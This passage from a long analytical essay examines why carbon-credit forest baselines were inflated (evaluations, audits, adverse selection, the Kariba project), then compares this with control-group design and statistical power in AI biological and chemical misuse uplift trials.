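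Swinfield and colleagues later tested whether evaluations find small savings because their maps miss clearing. In 36 project areas, a European Union map of tropical moist forest showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, while the projects' own documents reported 0.17%. When they used a narrower definition of loss, the two sources did not differ significantly. Missed clearing therefore can't explain the results of evaluations that used the EU map, including both of Guizar-Coutiño's. But the test did not cover Global Forest Change, which Tang and colleagues also used. The EU map also leaves out dry woodland, so the evidence remains weakest for dry African forests.

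Mitchard and colleagues also show that some of the donor areas were poor matches. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four donors were in savanna woodland and the fourth was more than 600 km away. The project was meant to keep a logging concession from becoming active and lay entirely within it, but none of its donors were in a logging concession. Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy*, a reply from a carbon credit rating firm, argues that donors don't have to look like the project if their forest loss follows the same pattern. That is a reasonable defence of synthetic controls in general, but it doesn't work well for this project because past losses can't reveal a threat from logging that hasn't started.

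Mitchard and colleagues also question the test West and colleagues used to accept a match. A blend passed if its total forest loss by the end of the trial period was within 0.5 percentage points of the project's, measured as a share of the project's area. Ten of the areas had lost forest on less than 0.5% of their land before the project began, so a blend for one of them could be wrong by more than 100% and still pass. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 areas failed at least one.

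They also removed a filter that favoured donors with similar deforestation in the surrounding 10 km, and the outcome reversed for seven areas. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less forest loss than its synthetic control to 2,500 hectares more. This shows that the estimate for a single project can be fragile, but it is weaker evidence of bias against projects. West and colleagues had added the filter to avoid comparing projects with land under too little threat, and removing it made the Colombian project look worse.

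Even a fragile method can reveal an extreme baseline. Calyx Global looked at a project where annual forest loss had never risen by more than 20% in the six years before the project began, and had not risen at all in the last four. The project's baseline had the loss increasing by 100% to 300% every year.

Mitchard and colleagues objected to drawing conclusions about all projects from 24 of the roughly 100 on Verra's register, as did Verra in its *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine*. The criticism was fair in 2023, but later studies have covered many more projects. Mitchard and colleagues also suggested that matching pixels might work better than synthetic controls. Guizar-Coutiño's team had already matched pixels, and when it switched to small plots in 2026, it still found that projects claimed 3.9 times what they had saved.

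### Could a hidden threat explain the gap?

If developers chose forests facing a threat that doesn't appear in the data, such as a land ownership dispute, the matched land would be safer than the project's forest, and the evaluation would underestimate what the project saved. Statisticians call such a threat an unobserved confounder because it is missing from the data but affects both where projects are located and how much forest disappears. Verra and others in the industry argued that local threats of this kind explained much of the gap.

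Researchers can calculate how powerful an unknown trait would have to be to explain a result, even though they can't measure the trait. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that some people might have genes that both led them to smoke and gave them lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so such a trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference.

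Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues applied the same reasoning to forests. They measured how strongly each known trait predicted both project location and forest loss, after accounting for the other traits, and found that travel time to the nearest town was the strongest predictor. They then recalculated the savings of the 23 projects with usable claims, supposing that a hidden trait one, two or three times as strong as travel time was acting in the projects' favour.

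| Strength of the hidden trait | Projects whose claims it could justify | Projects still over-credited |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden trait | 5 | 18 |
| As strong as travel time | 10 | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 15 | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 17 | 6 |

The result is less decisive than the paper's title suggests, because a hidden trait twice as strong as travel time could justify most projects' claims. But nobody has identified such a trait, and it would have to work in the same direction in project after project. It would be hard to overlook, since remoteness is already one of the best predictors of which forests survive. The team also chose a statistical model that gave the projects larger savings than the alternatives did, which makes the over-crediting it still found more convincing.

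Some other errors would favour the projects. If a project pushes clearing onto the land used for comparison, that land loses more forest and the project appears to have saved more than it did. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues kept their comparison plots at least 15 km away to limit this effect, but timber and beef markets can move clearing much farther.

### Why the total is 10.7 and the average 4.1

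Swinfield and colleagues combined the five evaluations in the first table with new estimates from PACT. Their 44 projects were 45% of those producing credits by 2020. Of the 44, 36 reduced deforestation compared with similar land, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The other eight lost more forest than the comparison land, one of them significantly more. Claims significantly exceeded the independent estimates in 32 of the 42 projects the team could test. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru claimed less than they had saved.

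In total, the projects claimed to have saved 10.7 times as many hectares as they probably did (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average of the individual projects' ratios is 4.1 (interval 2.7 to 7.0).

An invented example shows why the average ratio differs from the overall ratio. Three projects claim to save 100, 200 and 5,000 hectares but actually save 50, 50 and 400. Their ratios of claimed to actual savings are 2, 4 and 12.5, which average about 6. Together they claim 5,300 hectares and save 500, a ratio of 10.6, because the largest project dominates the total. If a fourth project claims 300 hectares but loses 100 more than similar land, the overall ratio rises to 14. The average stays at about 6 because it excludes projects that saved nothing.

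Both effects appear in the real data. Without the nine largest issuers of credits, the ratio falls to around 4.0. The average of 4.1 excludes the eight projects that did worse than their comparison land, so it describes a typical project among those that appear to have saved some forest. The 10.7 figure is the better guide to the effect on the atmosphere because it includes every project and gives large claims more weight. But it measures hectares, so it leaves out any error in how much carbon developers assigned to each hectare.

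The six evaluations are independent of the projects but not of each other. Both of Guizar-Coutiño's studies examined largely the same projects and used the same EU forest map as PACT. West and Guizar-Coutiño also co-wrote the synthesis. An error common to several evaluations would therefore make them agree on a wrong result without widening the confidence intervals. The researchers also have a stake in the remedy, though a less direct one than developers have in opposing it. The researchers recommend issuing credits only after comparing projects with similar land, and several of them founded or help govern Canopy PACT, an initiative to bring such science into the credit market.

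### Reference areas, satellites and forecasts

To find out where the excess came from, Swinfield and colleagues started with their own estimate of avoided loss and replaced its components, one at a time, with the developers'. They had the necessary data for 17 projects.

| What the team changed | Median avoided loss, % of forest a year | Change as a share of the whole gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: PACT estimate | 0.18 | |
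| Used the developers' figures for loss inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Replaced the matched land with the developers' reference areas | 0.64 | +57% |
| Adjusted the reference areas' loss to the developers' satellite data | 0.35 | −37% |
| Used the developers' forecast baselines | 0.95 | +78% |

The location of the reference areas helps explain the large jump at that step. One project in Peru had an adjacent reference area, but the land there was on average 13.8 hours from healthcare and 78% forested, compared with 25.5 hours and 95% for the project. Across the 17 projects, median annual forest loss was 0.69% in the reference areas and 0.41% on the matched land.

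Developers measured forest loss with their own satellite maps, which recorded less clearing inside the projects than the EU map did. Their figures for the reference areas were probably lower too, but the project documents didn't report them. To correct for this, the team next multiplied the EU figures for the reference areas by 0.58, the median ratio between the two sources inside the projects. This lowered the estimated savings. The team attributes the remaining rise, from 0.35% to 0.95%, to the developers' forecasting models.

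The shares of 57% and 78% add up to more than 100% because the satellite correction reduces the gap. The whole gap is 0.95 − 0.18 = 0.77 points. The first change adds 0.02, reference areas add 0.44, the satellite correction subtracts 0.29 and forecasting adds 0.60.

Without the satellite correction, forecasting would account for only the rise from 0.64% to 0.95%, or 40% of the gap. Its share therefore lies between 40% and 78%, depending on a conversion factor the team had to borrow. Swinfield and colleagues think the developers' maps are unlikely to have measured loss very differently in project and reference areas. But developers benefit from finding little loss inside the project and a lot in the reference area. If their maps did record relatively more loss in reference areas, the correction is too strong and the 78% figure overstates forecasting's share.

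The size of each step also depends on the order. Multiplying by 0.58 takes 0.29 percentage points off a loss of 0.69%, but only 0.17 off a loss of 0.41%. If the team had applied the correction before switching to the reference areas, both the correction and the switch would have been smaller.

The 57% also combines differences between places with any change over time. According to the paper's methods, the team measured loss in the reference areas over the years before each project, but measured loss on the matched land during the project. If a government cut deforestation across a whole region in the meantime, as Brazil did, the reference area would look like a bad choice even if it closely resembled the project.

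With only 17 projects, most of the steps were not statistically significant, including the difference in loss between reference areas and matched land. The table also uses medians, so the steps don't always equal the differences between the figures. For example, the medians of 0.69% and 0.41% are 0.28 points apart, but the reference-area step is 0.44 points. The overall gap between 0.18% and 0.95% is much more certain than its division into steps.

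In the same data, developers claimed to have avoided forest loss of 0.95% a year and recorded losses of about 0.2% inside their projects, which implies a typical baseline of about 1.1%. The matched land lost 0.41%, so the baselines were roughly two to three times too high, and the claimed savings about five times too high.

The 78% is also whatever the other steps left unexplained. It includes the effects of the trend that a developer projected, the map that assigned some of the expected clearing to the project, and any errors the team didn't isolate. If developers published the losses they measured in their reference areas, evaluators could use those figures instead of the borrowed 0.58 and see how much the forecasts had added.

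## Why did audits let inflated forest baselines through?

All of these projects had passed audits. The auditors' main task was to check that developers had followed an approved methodology, and a developer could follow one correctly and still produce a baseline that was far too high. Developers also chose and paid their auditors, and nearly everyone in the market earned more from larger claims. These incentives encourage deliberate inflation, but a baseline can also be too high because land under little threat is more likely to be enrolled, or because a forecast made in good faith turns out wrong.

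### What auditors check

An auditor examines a project's design, including its baseline, before Verra registers it. Later audits check the developer's claimed reductions before Verra issues credits. The developer picks the auditor from Verra's approved list and pays for the audit. In their 2025 critique of the market, West and colleagues point out that a strict auditor may damage its reputation by denying certification. Competition between auditors also leads to shorter audits by fewer or less experienced people.

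Auditors check whether a project follows Verra's rules but don't judge whether the rules work. They can check that the slopes in the reference area are similar enough to those in the project area, or that a trend is statistically significant. A baseline three times too high can pass both tests. In a statement quoted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, the auditors' trade association said that auditors assess whether projects conform to methodologies and registry rules, while issuing credits is "the responsibility of the program operator", meaning Verra.

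Even a check for compliance involves a lot of judgement. Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, counted more than 100 judgements that affected the number of credits in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Small biases can compound. If a calculation multiplies ten estimates that are each 5% too generous, the result is 63% too high, though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

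In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argued that auditors can't guarantee the quality of credits while developers select and pay the auditors. They looked at 95 projects already known to have overstated their benefits, including forest, rice-growing and cookstove projects. These projects had been audited 305 times, and 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had taken part in at least one of those audits. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objected that Giles and Coglianese had picked projects they knew to be bad from a register of 2,485. Giles and Coglianese replied that they had never meant the sample to be representative and had only wanted to see whether a handful of firms were responsible.

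The result makes it hard to blame a few careless auditors. But it doesn't show that payment by developers caused the failures, because independent auditors applying the same loose rules might have approved the same projects. To separate the effect of payment from the effect of loose rules, researchers would have to compare auditors paid by developers with auditors paid by someone else. Giles and Coglianese rely on studies of other industries for that kind of evidence.

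Loose rules can't be the whole explanation, because auditors also missed breaches of the existing rules. West and colleagues cite a review of 18 forest projects in which auditors often failed to notice that developers weren't meeting requirements to protect local people. When auditors did find violations, they often accepted the developer's justification without requiring a real correction.

### Who earns more from larger claims

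Verra sets the rules, approves the auditors and issues the credits. It is a nonprofit but depends on fees. It charges developers $0.23 for each tonne of reductions they claim, not counting credits set aside in a buffer pool that insures against fires and other losses (Verra, 2026). A claim of 100,000 tonnes costs $23,000 even if Verra approves only half of it.

Under this schedule, Verra loses little by cutting an individual claim. It gives up only some later fees, such as the $0.02 it charges when a buyer "retires" a credit (uses it to offset emissions, so that nobody can use it again). That is a better incentive than a fee per credit issued, which West and colleagues describe as typical of the market. But Verra still earns more from methodologies that allow larger claims. A developer would owe $2.3 million under a methodology that let it claim 10 million tonnes, but $230,000 under one that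 let it claim 1 million.

Developers helped write some of those methodologies. Wildlife Works, which runs forest projects, co-wrote VM0009, the one with the loosest rules on reference areas.

In most markets, buyers complain if a seller delivers less than promised, but a company that buys carbon credits receives nothing it can weigh or inspect, and generous baselines give it more credited tonnes for its money. Giles told Mongabay that developers, auditors, registries and buyers all "have the same interest" in more credits. That slightly overstates the buyers' interest, because they can suffer when the problem becomes public. Courts in several countries have ruled that companies break consumer law by calling products carbon-neutral on the basis of offsets. Sellers can suffer too. Swinfield and colleagues report that the controversy contributed to a fall of more than $1.1 billion in the value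 of the voluntary market in 2023. But a developer that inflates its baseline keeps all the extra revenue and bears only part of the damage to the market's reputation.

### Gaming, selection or honest error?

Gaming, selection and forecasting error can all produce the same inflated baseline, but they leave different evidence. Gaming means choosing an option because it raises the baseline. Selection means that land under little threat joins a scheme more often than land under heavy threat, even if everyone reports honestly. Forecasting error means that a reasonable prediction turned out wrong.

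| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Gaming | Developers' choices are near the top of what the rules allow, or their files contain lower forecasts they rejected |
| Selection | Baselines are right on average for all eligible land but too high for the land that joined |
| Honest error | Forecasts miss in both directions, unless one event affects many of them |

Honest errors in baselines can be large. Swinfield and colleagues cite comparisons from regions without a programme, where nobody had credits to gain. Predicted and measured forest loss there differed by as much as 100%. Pushpendra Rana, Forrest Fleischman and Amit Sharma studied a Brazilian project whose effect on forest loss depended on roads, livestock and the number of farms in ways that were hard to predict. According to REDD-Monitor's summary, *New research shows that social-ecological complexity creates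 “high levels of uncertainty”*, they argue that this uncertainty makes estimates fragile even without deceit, and also easier to manipulate.

But random error can't explain why the mistakes were so one-sided. Of the 44 projects that Swinfield and colleagues reviewed, 41 claimed more than the independent estimates supported. If the errors had been unrelated and equally likely to go either way, the chance of three or fewer claims being too low would have been less than one in a billion. However, the errors were related. In Brazil, a single government crackdown made many forecasts too high at once.

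The best evidence of gaming comes from the choice of methodology. West and colleagues built alternative baselines for four projects, and most were lower than the official ones. Swinfield and colleagues added independent estimates to the comparison. They found that the chosen methodology greatly overstated avoided forest loss for most projects, and that a different approved methodology, or different settings in the same one, could have given a more credible result. Across four projects, estimates from the VM0006 methodology did not differ significantly from the independent ones.

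The approved rules could therefore have produced reasonable estimates for at least some projects, which weakens the defence that developers had no better method. But four projects are a small sample, and estimates with wide margins of error can fail to differ significantly even when they are far apart. Also, 11 of the 44 projects did use VM0006, and developers who avoided it may have had innocent reasons. It was designed for landscapes where small clearings are scattered through the forest and people can reach most of it, so a project in a remote forest might not qualify.

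A developer can game a baseline without falsifying data by commissioning several forecasts of forest loss and submitting the highest. Suppose three forecasts come out at 80, 100 and 120 hectares a year, and the true figure is 100. The forecasts are right on average, but the submitted baseline is 20% too high. The auditor sees only that forecast and may find nothing wrong with it. To prove gaming, an investigator would need to see the other two forecasts and learn why the developer rejected them, and outsiders rarely have that information. According to West and colleagues, project documents usually don't even contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the baseline calculation.

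Reference areas are harder to interpret. Swinfield and colleagues found that in 14 of the 17 projects with mapped reference areas, the reference area included places easier to reach than anywhere in the project. Developers may have looked for accessible reference areas to raise their baselines. Or they may have chosen remote land for the projects, perhaps because it was cheap or easy to protect, and then struggled to find an equally remote reference area.

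### Why the wrong forests join

Economists call the second possibility adverse selection. It arises when landowners know more than the certifier about what will happen to their land and can decide whether to join.

Suppose a scheme gives five areas the same baseline of 100 hectares of forest loss a year and awards one credit for each hectare below it. Without any action, the areas would lose 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 hectares. The average is 100, so the baseline is right for the group. But the owners of the first two areas can earn 20 and 10 credits by signing up and changing nothing. The third would earn nothing, and the last two would have to cut their losses by 10 and 20 hectares before they could start earning credits. If only the first two join, the scheme can issue 30 credits a year without any reduction in forest loss.

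If all five had to join and give up credits for losses above the baseline, the last two would owe 30 credits and the errors would cancel out. The errors remain in a voluntary scheme because owners whose baselines are too low stay out.

The scheme can also miss the forests most in need of protection. Suppose each owner could save 15 hectares a year at a cost of $4 a hectare, and a credit sells for $10. The owner who expects to lose 110 hectares could cut that to 95 and earn five credits, worth $50, but the work would cost $60. That owner stays out, and so does the one who expects to lose 120. The other three join and save 45 hectares, but they receive 75 credits, 30 of them for losses that would never have happened.

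A stricter baseline reduces the number of unearned credits but also drives out owners who would have done real work:

| Baseline for every area | Owners who join | Credits issued | Hectares really saved | Unearned credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| 120 | 5 | 175 | 75 | 100 |

No single baseline in this example both avoids unearned credits and saves all 75 hectares. The certifier would need a separate, accurate baseline for each area, which forest methodologies try to provide by requiring a similar reference area. West and colleagues note that properly built baselines would remove the bias that comes from projects being in remote locations, because a project under little threat would get a low baseline and few credits. Selection therefore causes over-crediting only when baselines don't reflect differences in threat, and the reference areas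 that Swinfield and colleagues examined often didn't reflect them.

Governments can self-select into crediting schemes too. A country that expects deforestation to fall, perhaps because a road project has ended, has more reason to join a scheme that awards credits for reductions below its past deforestation rate. Swinfield and colleagues also warn that the prospect of joining could encourage extra clearing beforehand, which would raise the baseline.

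### The Kariba project

The Kariba project in northern Zimbabwe began in 2011 and was meant to protect more than 750,000 hectares of forest for 30 years. Its owner, Carbon Green Investments, worked with South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy that modelled the baseline under VM0009, handled the monitoring and sold the credits. South Pole's *The real facts on Kariba REDD+* (2023) says that the company received 25% of sales revenue and had to cover costs such as audits from that share. South Pole also bought credits when demand was weak, and later made an extra €18 million when prices rose. It therefore had a large stake in how many credits its own forecast of forest loss produced.

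VM0009 corrected bad forecasts only after ten years, when the developer had to compare the forecast with the actual forest loss in the reference area. If the forecast had been too high, the project would receive fewer credits in later years until the totals matched. Before that comparison, an auditor could correctly approve credits based on a forecast that was already proving wrong.

In January 2023, the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that the Kariba project had issued far too many credits. South Pole replied that it had followed the methodology "to the letter" and that predicting human behaviour was inherently uncertain. It also said it would not immediately sell the credits for 2019–2021 because it suspected that the reference area had lost less forest than predicted. Less than three weeks later, South Pole's *Fact check* (2023) claimed in its heading that Kariba "has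 not over-issued, nor will it ever over-issue" credits. That claim depended on the later correction, which required the project to stay in the scheme.

Verra suspended the Kariba project in October 2023 after an article in *The New Yorker*, and Carbon Green Investments withdrew it in 2024. In September 2025, Verra announced that the reference area had lost much less forest than forecast. Of the 26.8 million credits Verra had issued for the project, 15.2 million (57%) were excess. Buyers had already retired 10.3 million of them.

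The full error was larger. Verra had verified 42.0 million tonnes of reductions, including 10.1 million not yet issued as credits and 5.0 million in the buffer pool. illuminem's *Kariba, a deliberately manufactured 'scandal'*, an opinion piece defending the project, puts the corrected total at 13.6 million tonnes, about a third of the verified figure. REDD-Monitor's *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project* notes that Verra's figure of 15.2 million excess credits is far below the 27 million that Follow the Money had reported from South Pole's own data. The difference between the verified and corrected totals is 28.4 million tonnes, close to South Pole's figure, so South Pole may have included credits that Verra had verified but not issued.

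Even the 13.6 million may be too high, because the correction replaces the forecast with what happened in the reference area but doesn't test whether that area was a fair match for the project.

Verra asked Carbon Green Investments to buy and cancel 15.2 million credits from other projects as compensation. The company replied that Verra itself had issued the credits "after five separate audits" and should have noticed any problem then, according to NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*. It also asked for the data behind Verra's finding, which was reasonable because Verra's announcement gave the size of the excess but not the measurements needed to check it.

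The public record fits the forecasting explanation best. The illuminem piece calls the episode a standard correction and blames VM0009, which tended to overestimate losses when deforestation slowed after a project began. South Pole's *Response to Verra’s final update on its Section 6 review into Kariba* (2026) maintains that Verra's review confirmed South Pole had applied the methodology correctly. But a developer could follow VM0009 and still game the baseline, because the methodology left the choice of reference area so open. To settle the question, investigators would need to know which reference areas and forecasts South Pole considered in 2011, and when it first saw that actual losses were lower than forecast.

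Verra also asked the project's auditors to review their own work on trophy hunting, the handling of money and the sharing of benefits with local people. In 2026, Verra reported that the auditors had found no evidence of a breach. It acknowledged that they could only re-examine the evidence from their original audits, because the project's withdrawal had prevented them from gathering more.

Verra has little power over a developer that has left. Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025), in *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*, estimate that replacing the 10.3 million retired credits would cost about $37 million, even at the price of the lowest-rated forest credits. Verra's net assets were under $24 million. South Pole volunteered to cancel the 2.5 million credits it still held, but Badgley and colleagues see little reason to expect Carbon Green Investments to pay for the rest. A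 project with excess credits can leave with the money, or it can stay and keep paying its staff and auditors while earning nothing until it has made up the difference. Projects whose forecasts were too low don't have this incentive to leave. VM0009's correction was supposed to make forecasting errors even out over 30 years, but it can't do that if the projects with the most excess credits can leave.

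## What does the control group get in trials of AI misuse?

Researchers running a trial of AI misuse can measure how well a control group does the task without AI, so they don't need a forecast like the one South Pole made for Kariba. In nearly all the published trials, the control group can use the internet but not AI tools. The trials differ in which parts of the internet people can use, how long they have, and how strictly researchers enforce the ban on AI. In the largest laboratory trial, so few people in either group finished the task that even a doubling of the success rate could have gone undetected.

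Most of these trials test whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A developer that wants to release a model with light safeguards benefits if the control group does well, while anyone selling safeguards or campaigning for stricter rules benefits if it does badly.

### Plans on paper

OpenAI and RAND each published an early trial in 2024. Both trials compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues point out that early studies like these tested planning and finding information, not laboratory work.

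Developers still rarely ran such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven AI companies, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. It apparently includes only recent tests, since it omits OpenAI's 2024 study.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document in which it reported how it tested the model. Novices had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired them through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor and put 8 to 10 people in each group. The control group had "basic internet resources". The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

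| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The score measures the quality of a plan, so the ratio of 2.53 doesn't mean that 2.5 times as many people could have carried out their plans. Opus 4 raised the score by 38 percentage points, but every participant in every group still made at least one critical error in their plan.

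The ratio is also imprecise because the groups were so small. If ±13 points describes the spread among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6. A control score of 25% limits the ratio to 4, because nobody can score above 100%. A fivefold uplift, one of Anthropic's tests for significant added risk, was therefore impossible in this trial.

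The system card doesn't explain how Anthropic kept the control group from using AI, or whether it checked. If some of them did use it, the true uplift was probably larger than reported. In *Why Do We Take LLMs Seriously as a Potential Source of Biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic said it had chosen the internet for the control group because AI should be compared with "the most easily accessible alternative". By 2025, free chatbots were easily accessible too. A control group with a chatbot would probably have scored higher, so Anthropic's choice made its model look more dangerous, whereas a developer eager to avoid safeguards would want it to look safer.

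### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested the practical work of making a virus, which takes more than a good plan. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran their trial in the summer of 2025. The trial's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication.

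AI developers helped pay for a trial in which a finding of no uplift would suit them. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the main outcome measure before the trial began. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Forest auditors, by contrast, know whose project they are assessing, and the project's developer pays them.

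The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to find out for themselves which procedures and materials to use. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups.

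The researchers supplied laptops and phones that let the control group search the web but not use AI. Firewalls blocked even the summaries that search engines put above their results. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and the rules barred participants from studying the tasks at home.

The control group was well equipped in at least one respect, because it could use YouTube. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching than by reading. If the researchers had limited the control group to text, the AI might have looked more useful.

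As the first section reported, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also split the laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

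After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on such tasks, but its results are consistent with a moderate benefit, no effect or a small loss.

### Why the laboratory trial could miss a large effect

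Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder, and only 6.6% of the control group finished them. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

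Five of the 76 people in the control group finished. About 13 of the 77 people in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be significant on the researchers' one-sided test. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about 10 would have finished, and the difference would still not have been significant.

When a task is so hard that almost everybody fails, with or without help, a trial can't tell the groups apart. Statisticians call this a floor effect. It can produce a null result even when the researchers have chosen the right control condition and enforced it perfectly. Such a result doesn't show that the control group's tools were too good, or that the AI is safe. West and colleagues made a similar simplification with forests when they counted every project without a significant reduction in forest loss as having saved nothing.

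Conversely, so many people may succeed without AI that it has little room to improve the success rate. Hong and colleagues' control group did much better at growing cells than the researchers had expected. Because 55.3% of the group succeeded, AI could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most 1.8.

According to Hong and colleagues, the few earlier laboratory studies, including work reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone, but the pilot was too small to produce significant results.

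Suppose 3% of novices could complete a dangerous task with AI. A group of 10 would have about a 26% chance of at least one success, and a group of 100 would have about a 95% chance. Showing that AI raised the success rate would take many more people. If 1% of novices could do the task without AI, researchers would need about 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 3%.

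Researchers can get more information from a small trial by scoring partial progress, as Anthropic did with plans and Hong and colleagues did with laboratory steps. The drawback is that partial progress may not lead to success. Someone who completes ten of twelve steps has learned more than someone who completes two, but still has not made a virus.

### Biology and hacking at a keyboard

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues did. The study came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It tested novices on biology questions and computer-based design tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest.

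Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 participants, who could program, to work with or without AI, typically on one coding task each. Participants working with AI had access to several leading models at once.

The control group could search the internet but had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The testing platform recorded every use of its own models, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that people used AI elsewhere. They argue that most participants answering the written questions had little reason to cheat, because they were working on site for hourly pay with no bonus for good results.

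People answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and just over 17% with it, so accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds, or right answers compared with wrong ones, were about 5 to 95 without AI and 17 to 83 with it, and these rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.9.

On one long virology task, the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, which is no clear difference. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues think this let participants read about the right approach instead of having to find it. If so, giving the control group a single document removed most of the uplift. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

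In the study, novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests with expert results. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores don't measure what a specialist could do in a day.

Published trials of hacking are scarcer. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a novice used an AI tool to attempt reconstructed challenges from a hacking contest over almost a year. The study compares this person with the 29 people who had entered the contest the year before. Nobody attempted the reconstructed challenges without AI over the same period, so any difference could come from the AI, the person, the extra months or changes to the challenges. This baseline is more like a forest reference level built from past years than a control condition.

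Even a perfect control group can't make up for unrealistic tasks. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who was working on a larger hacking study and worried mainly about whether the laboratory tasks resembled attacks on real computer networks: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift".

### Smaller control groups in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card. PhD biologists with no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

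The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The control group of six, who had only the internet, did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group, averaging 11.6 failures according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

The same card also reports an earlier trial, with its own control group of 11, in which people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures. Oddly, that was fewer than people later averaged with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had only three. The extra day to rest and rethink may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance.

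In a second exercise that Anthropic also called an "uplift trial", ten PhD biologists planned a catastrophic attack with the model's help. The card describes no control group. Expert graders judged how much the model had contributed and compared the plans with those from earlier models.

The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a chemistry trial in which seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift", but with only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result considerably.

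In biology, the June card describes five teams of three people, all with access to the model. The teams themselves reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task. In another exercise, teams of two designed a defence against an invented crop disease in 16 hours. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With an eight-hour working day, these estimates imply that AI made the teams 20 to 48 times as fast.

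Such an estimate has the same weakness as a forest developer's forecast, because nobody observed a team doing the work without AI. The graders were also judging work that already existed, which may make it hard to imagine how someone would have started from nothing. Experts may still estimate well, but the card includes no results from an unaided team to check their estimates against.

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes ratings by experts and a similar team exercise, but no unaided group. Seven of the nine participants in the exercise said they could not have completed the task without the model. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

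That is a reasonable way to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic already applied strict biological safeguards to these models, and a costly trial might have made no difference. But this approach leaves less evidence of how much the models add to what people can do now. The control group had 11 people in the trial of Opus 4.5, 6 in the virus trial of Mythos Preview and 3 in the chemistry trial of Mythos 5.

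### Keeping AI out of the control group

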